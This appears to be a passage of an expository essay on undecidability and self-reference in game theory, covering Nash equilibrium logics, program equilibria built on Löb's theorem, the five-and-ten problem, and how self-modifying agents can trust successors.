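| Top | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Middle | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |

Bottom and Centre would give both players 5, but player 2 would then prefer Right, which gives her 6. Against Right, player 1 prefers Top. Against Top, player 2 prefers Left, and against Left, player 1 prefers Middle. Middle and Left form an equilibrium, since neither player would then prefer to switch. Δ recommends Middle to player 1 and rejects Top and Bottom. The rejections follow from the axioms, which imply that any possible decision is part of some equilibrium. The recommendation also requires the set of possible decisions to be as large as the axioms allow.

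The second game is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the players can't randomise, the game has no equilibrium, so Δ rejects both options. Randomising would help here, as it helped Holmes, but Hu and Kaneko consider only pure strategies.

In the Battle of the Sexes, Δ neither recommends nor rejects either option. Each option is part of an equilibrium, so Δ cannot reject it in the way it rejects Top. The axioms also do not allow both options for both players, because the board game is not a best response to a hike. The same is true of the two cars in the one-lane street, since going and waiting each belong to one equilibrium.

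### Two models of the same beliefs

Hu and Kaneko prove the result by constructing two models in which everything in Δ is true. Each model is a single imaginary world with the game's payoffs, where both players believe exactly what is true. In the first world, the board game is the only possible decision for each player. Each player makes one prediction, which is correct, and the board game is the best choice against it. Adding the hike to either player's possible decisions would violate the first axiom. In the second world, the hike is the only possible decision for each player, and Δ is true for the same reasons.

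Anything that Δ proves must be true in both worlds. "The board game is a possible decision for player 1" is true in the first world and false in the second, so Δ neither proves nor refutes it.

Every subsolution gives a model of this kind, so Δ can recommend an option only if every subsolution contains it. Hu and Kaneko show that Δ does recommend every such option. Suppose two friends are going on a picnic, and each can pack a corkscrew or leave it at home. Both get 1 if there is at least one corkscrew, and 0 otherwise. Every combination is an equilibrium except the one with no corkscrew. In one subsolution, player 1 packs a corkscrew and player 2 may do either. In the other, their roles are reversed. Both subsolutions include packing one for each player, so Δ recommends it, but doesn't settle whether leaving it at home is also a possible decision.

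Hu and Kaneko also prove that when Δ leaves I₁(s) open, no formula about the payoffs and the players' beliefs about them is provably equivalent to I₁(s). Studying the game more closely therefore won't help the player determine whether I₁(s) holds.

The 2014 paper is a preliminary draft. Hu and Kaneko (2026) write in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* that a formal treatment of the Nash theory with explicit layers of belief remains open. But the argument from two models is simple enough to check by hand in the Battle of the Sexes.

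### Whether the player can notice

When Δ rules out both options in matching pennies, the player can conclude that his criterion has failed and adopt another, such as taking the first option on the list. Hu and Kaneko argue that the player in the Battle of the Sexes may be unable to do this, because he may not notice that his criterion doesn't settle which option to choose.

Their models partly support this. In the first world, player 1 believes that the board game is a possible decision, so Δ doesn't prove that he lacks this belief. If he can only draw conclusions from Δ, he will never conclude that Δ leaves the question open.

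He could notice the problem in other ways, though. A short program can find the equilibria in a four-cell table and check whether they are interchangeable. The player Hu and Kaneko describe in 2026 can do the same, because he can make the same inferences as a theorist studying the game from outside. In an unsolvable game, he runs into several subsolutions and has difficulty choosing one, which suggests that he notices the problem. The inability to notice it therefore seems to affect only a player who can only draw conclusions from Δ.

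### Comparison with Gödel's theorem

Hu and Kaneko's result resembles Gödel's first theorem in that a consistent set of axioms leaves a sentence neither proved nor refuted. They call their result much simpler, and it is also weaker. Adding Gödel's sentence to the axioms does not remove the incompleteness. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, adding the shared belief that the board game is a possible decision for both players lets the axioms rule out the hike, leaving no option undecided.

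Another difference is that Gödel's sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers even though the axioms do not prove it, whereas no fact makes the board game the right choice in the Battle of the Sexes. The sentence "The board game is a possible decision" is undecidable relative to Δ because the game has several solutions. A program can check any finite game for interchangeable equilibria, so that problem is decidable.

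Hu and Kaneko attribute the difficulty to discord between the players' payoffs. This explanation fits the Battle of the Sexes but seems too narrow. If either outing gave both players a payoff of 1 as long as they went together, they would have nothing to disagree about, but the game would still have two equilibria that are not interchangeable, so the theorem would still apply.

An earlier paper, Kaneko and Nagashima's *Game Logic and its Applications I* (1996), studies a three-player game with a single equilibrium, whose probabilities involve √51. The players commonly know that an equilibrium exists, but the language they reason in has no name for that number, so they can neither prove nor refute that some specific combination of strategies is commonly known to be the equilibrium. Adding names for such numbers to the language removes the difficulty.

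### Rationality as provability

In *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, Ewerhart (1997) found an undecidable sentence much closer to Gödel's in a short version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. If player 1 stops at once, he gets 2 and player 2 gets −1. If he passes and player 2 stops, he gets 0 and she gets 1. If both pass, player 1 chooses either 3 for himself and 0 for player 2, or 1 for himself and 2 for her.

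The standard analysis works backwards from the end. At the last move, player 1 would take 3 over 1, so player 2 does better to stop than to pass. Player 1 can foresee this, so he stops at once and gets 2. Aumann (1996), in *A Note on the Centipede Game*, derives the same first move if it is common knowledge that the players choose rationally at every point the play actually reaches.

Ewerhart's players rely only on what they can prove in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. A strategy is provably impossible if Peano arithmetic proves that a player who meets the given assumptions will not choose it. A rational player chooses a best response to the opponent's strategies that are not provably impossible. In the centipede game, the player treats provably impossible strategies as infinitely less likely than the others.

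Ewerhart defines common rationality with a pair of formulas, C₁ and C₂. C₁ should mean that player 1 is rational and assumes C₂, while C₂ should mean that player 2 is rational and assumes C₁. Since each definition uses the other, it isn't obvious that such formulas exist. Ewerhart gives every formula a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also be about formulas. The diagonal lemma, a general version of the construction behind Gödel's sentence, then guarantees that some pair of formulas is provably equivalent to these descriptions in Peano arithmetic.

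If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that player 2 stops. It proves that player 1 will not take 1 when he could have 3, so player 2 has to stop unless Peano arithmetic also proves that player 1 will not pass at his first move and then take 3. A proof that player 2 stops would therefore have to show that this second statement has no proof. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that even one has no proof would show that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

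If Peano arithmetic is consistent, player 2 will stop if she gets to move, but neither player can prove it. Player 1 therefore cannot rule out that she will pass. If he thinks the chance that she will pass is above two thirds, passing looks better to him than stopping, because his expected payoff from passing is 3 times that chance, which is more than the 2 he is sure to get by stopping. When he passes, she stops, and he gets 0 instead of 2.

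Someone outside the game can work out more than the players can. Ewerhart gives a mechanical procedure that determines, for any strategy in a finite game, whether it is possible and whether the answer is provable in Peano arithmetic. The procedure eliminates the circular references one at a time, leaving sentences about provability that a machine can check. In the centipede game, "player 2 will not pass" reduces to "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Unlike the Battle of the Sexes, this game has a correct answer, but the players cannot derive it.

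Sometimes a missing proof is useful. Ewerhart also considers the following game, which the economists Tilman Börgers and Larry Samuelson studied in 1992.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A cautious player gives some probability to every option he cannot exclude. As long as player 1 cannot exclude Right, he chooses Top, and player 2 responds with Left. But if he can then exclude Right, Bottom is as good as Top. Player 2 can no longer exclude Bottom, which makes Right reasonable for her again. Börgers and Samuelson concluded that cautious rationality could not be defined for such games. In Ewerhart's model, player 2 never chooses Right, but player 1 cannot prove this. He therefore keeps giving Right some probability and chooses Top, so the cycle never starts. Cubitt and Sugden's *Common Reasoning in Games* (2011) resolves paradoxes of this kind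 by replacing common knowledge with what the players can derive by common reasoning.

Ewerhart suggests avoiding undecidability by giving each player a private model of what the opponent assumes and how the opponent reasons and acts. Player 1's assumptions can then differ from those player 2 attributes to him. Ewerhart sketches this remedy but proves nothing about it. In a related approach, Benassi and Gentilini (1999), in *Common Knowledge and Common Rationality Through Provability Logic*, treat agents as separate formal systems that are individually consistent but inconsistent with one another. They prove that a formal system of common rationality exists for these agents.

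A player's private model of the other player can give a definite prediction, but the prediction may be wrong. In the Battle of the Sexes, each player might model the other as someone who always gives way. Player 1 would then play the board game alone while player 2 hiked alone.

### Adding a convention

Real couples often choose an outing by following a habit or taking turns. Hu and Kaneko accept that such additions can solve the problem, and do not regard the need for them as a failure of Nash's theory. In their view, the theory shows when players can reach a decision using only logic and knowledge of the payoffs, and when they need something more, such as a social norm.

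Their 2026 paper represents the addition as an identifier, an equilibrium that both players include in their predictions. It could be an equilibrium that is better for both players, or a focal point, one that stands out to both. The identifier determines a unique subsolution only if it belongs to just one subsolution. Either equilibrium in the Battle of the Sexes meets this condition, but no equilibrium in the following game does.

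| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the identifier is the pair A and X. Player 1 might also accept C, which does as well as A against X, and player 2 might also accept Y, which does as well as X against A. If they choose C and Y, both get 0. A convention that required player 1 to choose A and player 2 to choose X would avoid this, so the example counts only against this way of using an identifier, not against conventions in general.

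A shared signal does not remove the need for a convention. Suppose both people in the Battle of the Sexes see the same fair coin toss, and both play the board game on heads and hike on tails. Each then averages 1.5, compared with 2/3 if they randomise separately at the mixed equilibrium. But the game with the coin is still unsolvable. Hiking on heads and playing on tails is also an equilibrium, and so is ignoring the coin and always hiking. The players do badly if they follow different equilibria, so the 2014 theorem still applies. To solve the problem, they have to believe that they will both follow the same plan, and the coin alone gives them no reason to. An agreement can give them one, since each does best to keep to the plan if the other does.

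*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the same problem for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance instead of deciding after each new piece of information. The paper asks how two such agents could come to predict and trust each other. According to the paper, most accounts of how agents reach an equilibrium have them play the game repeatedly, in fact or in imagination. This repetition gives them something to learn from beyond the payoffs of a single game.

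Another possibility is to change the criterion for a good decision. Under rationalizability, a player accepts an option that is best against at least one option the other might accept. Under the dominant-strategy criterion, he gives up predicting and accepts only an option that is best whatever the other does. With suitable beliefs about the payoffs, neither criterion leaves any option undecided. These are the verdicts on player 1's options when nobody randomises:

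| Game | Nash criterion | Rationalizability | Dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equilibrium | Accepts only Middle | Accepts only Middle | Rejects all three |
| Matching pennies | Rejects both | Accepts both | Rejects both |
| Battle of the Sexes | Undecided | Accepts both | Rejects both |

In the Battle of the Sexes, both alternatives give definite verdicts, but a verdict that accepts both outings or rejects both does not help player 1 choose between them.

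### Whether a convention stays within the rules

Hu and Kaneko build on the economist Leif Johansen's postulate that a player bases decisions only on the available actions and the payoffs. A convention violates this postulate because it adds other information. But a player who follows a convention is still rule-bound, as is one who has a default action. If both players in the Battle of the Sexes run a program with the line "if there are several subsolutions, choose the one player 1 prefers", they both play the board game.

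A rule for choosing also has to suit the game. "Take the first option on your list" works in the Battle of the Sexes if both players' lists have the same order. In the one-lane street, where one car has to go and the other has to wait, the same rule makes both cars do the same thing.

If a designer writes a suitable convention into both programs, the players can follow it without changing their rules. Players without one need some way to revise their beliefs. *Epistemic Infinite-Regress Logics* (Hu and Kaneko, 2022) places this revision after the private reasoning, when the players have interacted. Each may then change some basic beliefs before reasoning again. A procedure for such revisions could be part of a player's program. But if the players revise their beliefs separately, one may settle on the board game and the other on the hike.

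## Programs that decide by proving things about each other

The players in the Battle of the Sexes had to predict each other's choices from the payoffs. Two programs can do better if each reads the other's source code before it chooses. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that companies do something similar when they read each other's bylaws.

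The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Critch and colleagues use these payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

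Now suppose each player writes a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's text as input. The players are then in a larger game, in which they choose programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the Nash equilibria of this larger game program equilibria. In one of them, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects.

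Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and object that its cooperation is brittle, because if two designers write it in different languages, their programs will defect against each other. A more flexible program would have to predict what the other program will do.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

The obvious way for a program to choose its move is to give its own source code to the other program, run it, and copy the move it makes. If both programs do this, neither finishes, just as the two cars with simulators never finished.

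Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that has a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end, after 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both copies always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5 per cent of the time and gets 0 when it does. The defector's designer averages 1.1, well below the 2 available from mutual cooperation.

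### Searching for proofs

A program can also end the loop by searching for a proof of what its opponent will do and limiting the length of the search. The programs that Critch and colleagues study go through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and check whether it is a valid proof of some statement about the opponent. There are finitely many such strings, so the search always ends. If the program finds no proof, it takes its default action.

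Two of these programs differ in what they try to prove and in which action they take by default:

- CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", looks for a proof that the opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.
- DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

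If the proof system proves only true statements, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, and DUPOC never cooperates with one that defects. CUPOD therefore looks like the nicer program.

The limit k on proof length matters even against a trivial opponent. Suppose CUPOD meets a program that always defects. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates and gets 0, because no proof that its opponent defects fits into ten characters. With k = 1 billion, the proof fits easily, so CUPOD defects.

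When CUPOD plays against a copy of itself, each program defects only if it first finds a proof that the other will defect. One might think that such a proof would have to show that the copy finds a proof, which would have to show that the first program finds one, and so on forever. No endless proof fits within k characters, so on this view both searches should fail and both programs should cooperate by default. The same reasoning implies that two copies of DUPOC defect.

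Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do against each other. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 per cent predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. In fact, when k is large enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect.

### Löb's theorem

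The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it can already prove P, even though the statement only expresses confidence in the system's own proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves the contradiction.

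For two copies of DUPOC, let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true. P is therefore a self-fulfilling statement, and the proof system can verify this by examining the code. Leaving aside the length limit, the rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences supplies a sentence Q that is provably equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P".
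2. Suppose Q is provable. Then the system also proves "if Q is provable, then P". It can check the proof of Q, so it proves that Q is provable as well. Together these give a proof of P.
3. A proof of P makes the programs cooperate. So if Q is provable, P is true.
4. Step 3 has established exactly what Q states, so we have proved Q.
5. Since Q is provable, step 3 now gives P.

A proof about the two searches can use a general fact about what a search would do if it succeeded, and Q lets the argument refer to itself without repeating itself. The proof therefore doesn't have to follow the searches down level by level, which a simulation would have to do and which the audiences had assumed a proof must do too.

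The proof must also fit within k characters. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which requires the limit to grow faster than the logarithm of k. Roughly, this is because the proof has to mention the number k, and the number of digits in k grows as its logarithm. The limit in these programs is k itself, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

| Pairing | k too small for a proof | k large |
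|---|---|---|
| Two copies of CUPOD | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Two copies of DUPOC | Both defect | Both cooperate |

The intuitive answer is right in the first column, where the default decides the outcome. More reasoning helps one pair and harms the other. Two copies of CUPOD get 2 each when they can barely reason, but 1 each when they reason well.

Löb's theorem rules out mutual cooperation in this pairing once k is large, so both programs find a proof and defect. The pairing can look like another game with several solutions because CUPOD's code also seems to fit an outcome in which neither program finds a proof and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues observe of a similar program that the two outcomes are not symmetric, because the program acts on finding a proof and not on failing to find one.

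Reversing DUPOC's response gives a program more like the contrary driver. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. If it met its copy and found such a proof, the copy would find one too, and both would defect. Each would then have proved something false, which is impossible if the proof system proves only truths. So neither finds a proof, and both cooperate by default. An outside observer can work out what the programs do, although no proof of it fits within their limit. Even this pair produces a definite outcome, because each program cooperates once its search ends without a proof.

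### Cooperation between different programs

The proof for DUPOC doesn't depend on the two programs being copies. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which resembles DUPOC but has no limit on proof length. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". If A is provable, the second cooperates, and if B is provable, the first cooperates. So if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both true. From this conditional, Löb's theorem yields a proof of "A and B".

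The two FairBots can therefore be written in different programming languages, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. The FairBots can even use axioms that contradict each other, provided both systems include everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument.

The designers are also in a program equilibrium when both submit DUPOC with a large k. Each gets 2, and neither can do better by switching programs, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector and so an opponent can never get 3 from it. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Reading source code changes which outcomes are possible, but the designers still face the familiar problem of several equilibria when choosing what to write.

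Barasz and colleagues dislike that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition excludes unconditional cooperators.

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. To show that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot finds no proof that this program cooperates. As in Ewerhart's centipede game, showing that something has no proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in Peano arithmetic with this assumption added as an axiom, which lets it cooperate with its copy and with FairBot.

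Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with limited proof searches. Critch and colleagues were less sure, and listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They also left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would mean that both searches fail. Symmetry doesn't prove this, because the programs are not exact mirror images. Exchanging the two actions in the code does not exchange them inside the proof checker. Both programs stop for any given k, so running them would settle the question for that k, but the run would take far too long for interesting values of k.

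The time needed to check strings in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the search order. DUPOC finishes in a fraction of a second if the first string it checks is the proof of cooperation. They conjecture that a version with a more intelligent search could run on an ordinary computer, but they did not build one.

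The result also holds when the programs choose partly at random. In one variant, the program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies with q = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent if their random choices are independent.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same kind of argument. Suppose two organisations have inspected each other thoroughly, and each is disposed to cooperate once it is sure that the other will. They could then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate, and the prediction would come true because both had read it. Organisations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection could stop cooperating when they become more transparent. The theorem doesn't establish that institutions can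 use the argument. It applies to reasoners that can represent their own derivations and the effort needed to produce them, and an organisation might distrust a circular argument.

### The five-and-ten problem

Another of their programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Two copies with a large enough k both defect, even though the rule seems a sensible precaution. In the logic these programs use, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the statement is true simply because neither program cooperates.

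An agent can make this mistake without an opponent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that receives whichever amount it chooses, and that takes ten dollars unless it proves that five is better. It makes the mistake when its proof search is long enough. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets five, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing".

Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the five dollars and gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this by reasoning about its own code. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

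Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical error and P is true. The mistake is using P to infer what the agent would have received if it had taken ten. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's own choice keeps P true.

The argument has the same form as the one that makes two copies of DUPOC cooperate. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of whatever statement the agent's response to that proof would make true, even if the response is a bad one. Designers can benefit from this if they choose the statement well, as with DUPOC. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's rule responds to a bad statement, and the agent ends up with five dollars less than it could have had. The agent has a valid proof and would have done better without it, so its failure differs from the lack of an answer that Gödel's theorem suggests for self-referential reasoners.

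The obvious repairs only partly work. One is to redesign the agent so that it searches for any proof of what each choice would bring, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better option. The redesigned agent takes ten in this example because the environment is so simple that the legitimate proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the environment becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated environment the agent may find a spurious proof first.

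Replacing proof with probability brings a related difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take five gives probability zero to taking ten, so calculating what to expect given that it takes ten means dividing by zero. A little doubt makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be misleading. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it expects to be damaged in that case, so it can go left for that reason without learning anything about the right path.

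Demski and Garrabrant also consider forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it can learn over many similar decisions what each action brings. This probably works for the choice between five and ten dollars, but it can mislead an agent when others respond to its general policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire someone who steals as a policy. The results of random thefts are therefore a poor guide to the consequences of choosing to steal.

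People seem to have no trouble taking the ten dollars. When we look at an agent from outside, we separate it from its environment and ask what the environment would do given each choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the environment cannot simply observe where that separation lies, and they don't claim to know how people manage it.

### Trusting a reasoner with the same axioms

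Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can rely on its own proofs that it hasn't written out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised this problem in a 2013 manuscript about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) gives several simple versions.

A machine may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable, but it still has to prove A. It could do so using "if A is provable, then A", but by Löb's theorem it can prove that statement only if it can already prove A. So it has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it has already established that A is provable. The same problem arises without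 an assistant when the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write down.

A designer could handle both cases by letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable. Weaver describes two further cases where this is not enough. In one, the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable" but cannot prove either part. In the other, it must prove that every number has some property before it may act. It proves that it could verify the property for each number, but it cannot prove that every number has it.

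This second case can arise in any consistent system of the relevant kind. An example is the property of not encoding a proof of 0 = 1. If a number has this property, the system can prove that it does by a mechanical check. If a number lacks it, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number has the property. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves that it can prove every case. But the statement that every number has the property is equivalent to the system's consistency, which the system cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

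Weaver's remedy is to add a notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general principle for the reverse inference. The system also does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is true or false. With these restrictions, the enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The designer then adds a rule that "A is assertible" permits every action that A permits, which lets the machine act in all four cases.

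This solves the problem as Weaver states it, but the machine now acts on sentences that it may be unable to prove. For the machine to be safe, the original axioms must also be true, not just consistent, and the designer has to be right about this because the machine cannot check it. For example, adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent to Peano arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But adding Weaver's notion of assertibility to that system yields a proof that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence is assertible, and the machine may do anything.

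### Handing over the power to act

Acting on one reported proof is easier to justify than building a successor that will act on its own. Before building the successor, an agent must approve every judgment the successor might make, without knowing what those judgments will be. An agent that considers rewriting itself faces the same problem.

The agent could choose a successor with weaker axioms that its own axioms prove reliable. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker one, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but nonstandard, and thinks any solution to the problem as posed will probably be nonstandard too.

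In Weaver's own solution, each agent has to prove that its action will achieve the goal, or that this is assertible, or assertibly assertible, up to some number of repetitions. Each agent's number is one greater than its successor's, so each agent can accept whatever its successor accepts. In an endless line of agents, the numbers would have to decrease forever, which ordinary whole numbers cannot do. The axioms about these numbers are still consistent, because any single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms. Weaver suggests thinking of the first number as very large and unspecified. The agents can then justify activating each other, but only by using numbers that have no definite values.

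A more conventional option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, as in the earlier case of the assistant. For an agent that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests that this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. That restriction might rule out many useful improvements.

An agent can also trust itself too easily. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button, but can do it on any day. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. Each later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. In the logical model they study, naive attempts to avoid this leave the agent unable to justify even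 obviously safe changes to itself.

Some proof-based agents avoid both problems in favourable conditions. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on a result that certain agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He shows that agents can prove these facts in environments with a particular causal structure.

### Expected value instead of proof

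Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this to study agents that maximise expected value and do not need proof that an action will succeed. They ask when such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself, and present their results as mathematical sketches.

Demski and colleagues' first result concerns a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. They assume that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how the agent produces it. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the two are equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent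 that has already chosen all its future actions never has to trust a successor whose decisions it doesn't know.

An earlier version of the theory chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, red has the higher expected payoff. The agent can therefore settle on the worse of two equilibria, and it would have good reason to rewrite itself to make both choices together.

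Demski and colleagues have to rule out such cases by assumption to show that this agent would not choose to rewrite itself. They also assume that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew which option it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent no longer needs to prove that its reasoning is sound, but it needs a confidence in its estimates that a real agent with limited time to think could seldom justify.

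## Computing or learning what another agent will do

DUPOC predicts its copy correctly because both programs have a rule that makes the prediction come true. A player who wants to do well against any opponent can't count on the opponent having such a rule. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) considers players that are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and that exchange their programs before the game. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's conclusion that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but can't "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

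No program can respond optimally to every opposing program, as the game of matching pennies shows. Player 1 wins if the two coins match. Let A be any program for player 1 that reads its opponent's text to decide which side of its coin to show. Player 2 can use a program q that runs A on q's own text and shows the opposite side. If A stops, it loses to q, although it would have won by showing the other side. If A never stops, it never shows a coin. Randomising does not help, because q can compute A's odds and show whichever side A is less likely to show, or heads if the odds are even. A's best response would be to show that side with certainty, but A shows it at most half the time.

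The example already assumed unlimited computing power. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that even a device for solving the halting problem would not be enough, because a machine with such a device can predict ordinary machines but not, in general, other machines with the same device.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally if they play only games from a natural subset of the solvable ones and meet only opponents whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. A designer therefore has to know something about the opponents before choosing an algorithm.

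### Best responses that no program can find

A best response can be uncomputable even for a player who moves last and has no one left to predict. Tashiro (1997) constructs such a game in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*. Player 1 names a whole number x, player 2 sees it and names a whole number y, and each player then takes a loss. Every program and every complete record of a program's run has a code number. Player 2 loses x if y is the code number for the record of program x stopping when given x as its input, and x + y + 1 otherwise.

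A machine can compute the payoffs for any given pair x and y, because it can check whether y is a correct record of program x's run. Player 2's best reply is to name that record if x stops, and to name 0 if x never stops, since then no record exists. A program that always found her best reply would solve the halting problem, since we could run it on x and check whether the number it returned was a record. No program can solve the halting problem, so none can compute her best reply to every x, even though backward induction assigns her one.

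The difficulty disappears if the players choose at the same time. Player 1's costs mirror player 2's, and both naming 0 is an equilibrium. Tashiro shows that a program can check whether any other pair of choices is also an equilibrium.

In this game, always naming 0 leaves player 2 at most 1 worse off than the best reply would, but she can lose everything in an earlier game, which Michael Rabin published in 1957 and Tashiro describes. Player 1 names x, player 2 names y, and player 1 then names z. Player 1 wins if a certain program h, given z, outputs x + y. Infinitely many numbers are not outputs of h, so player 2 can always win by choosing y to make x + y one of them. But Rabin chose h so that no program can list infinitely many such numbers. If a program could always win as player 2, we could produce such a list by running it on x = 0, 1, 2 and so on and writing down x + y each time. So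 any program player 2 follows loses to some choice of x and z.

Both games need infinitely many options. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) proves that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is computable, but that no algorithm finds an equilibrium for every such game.

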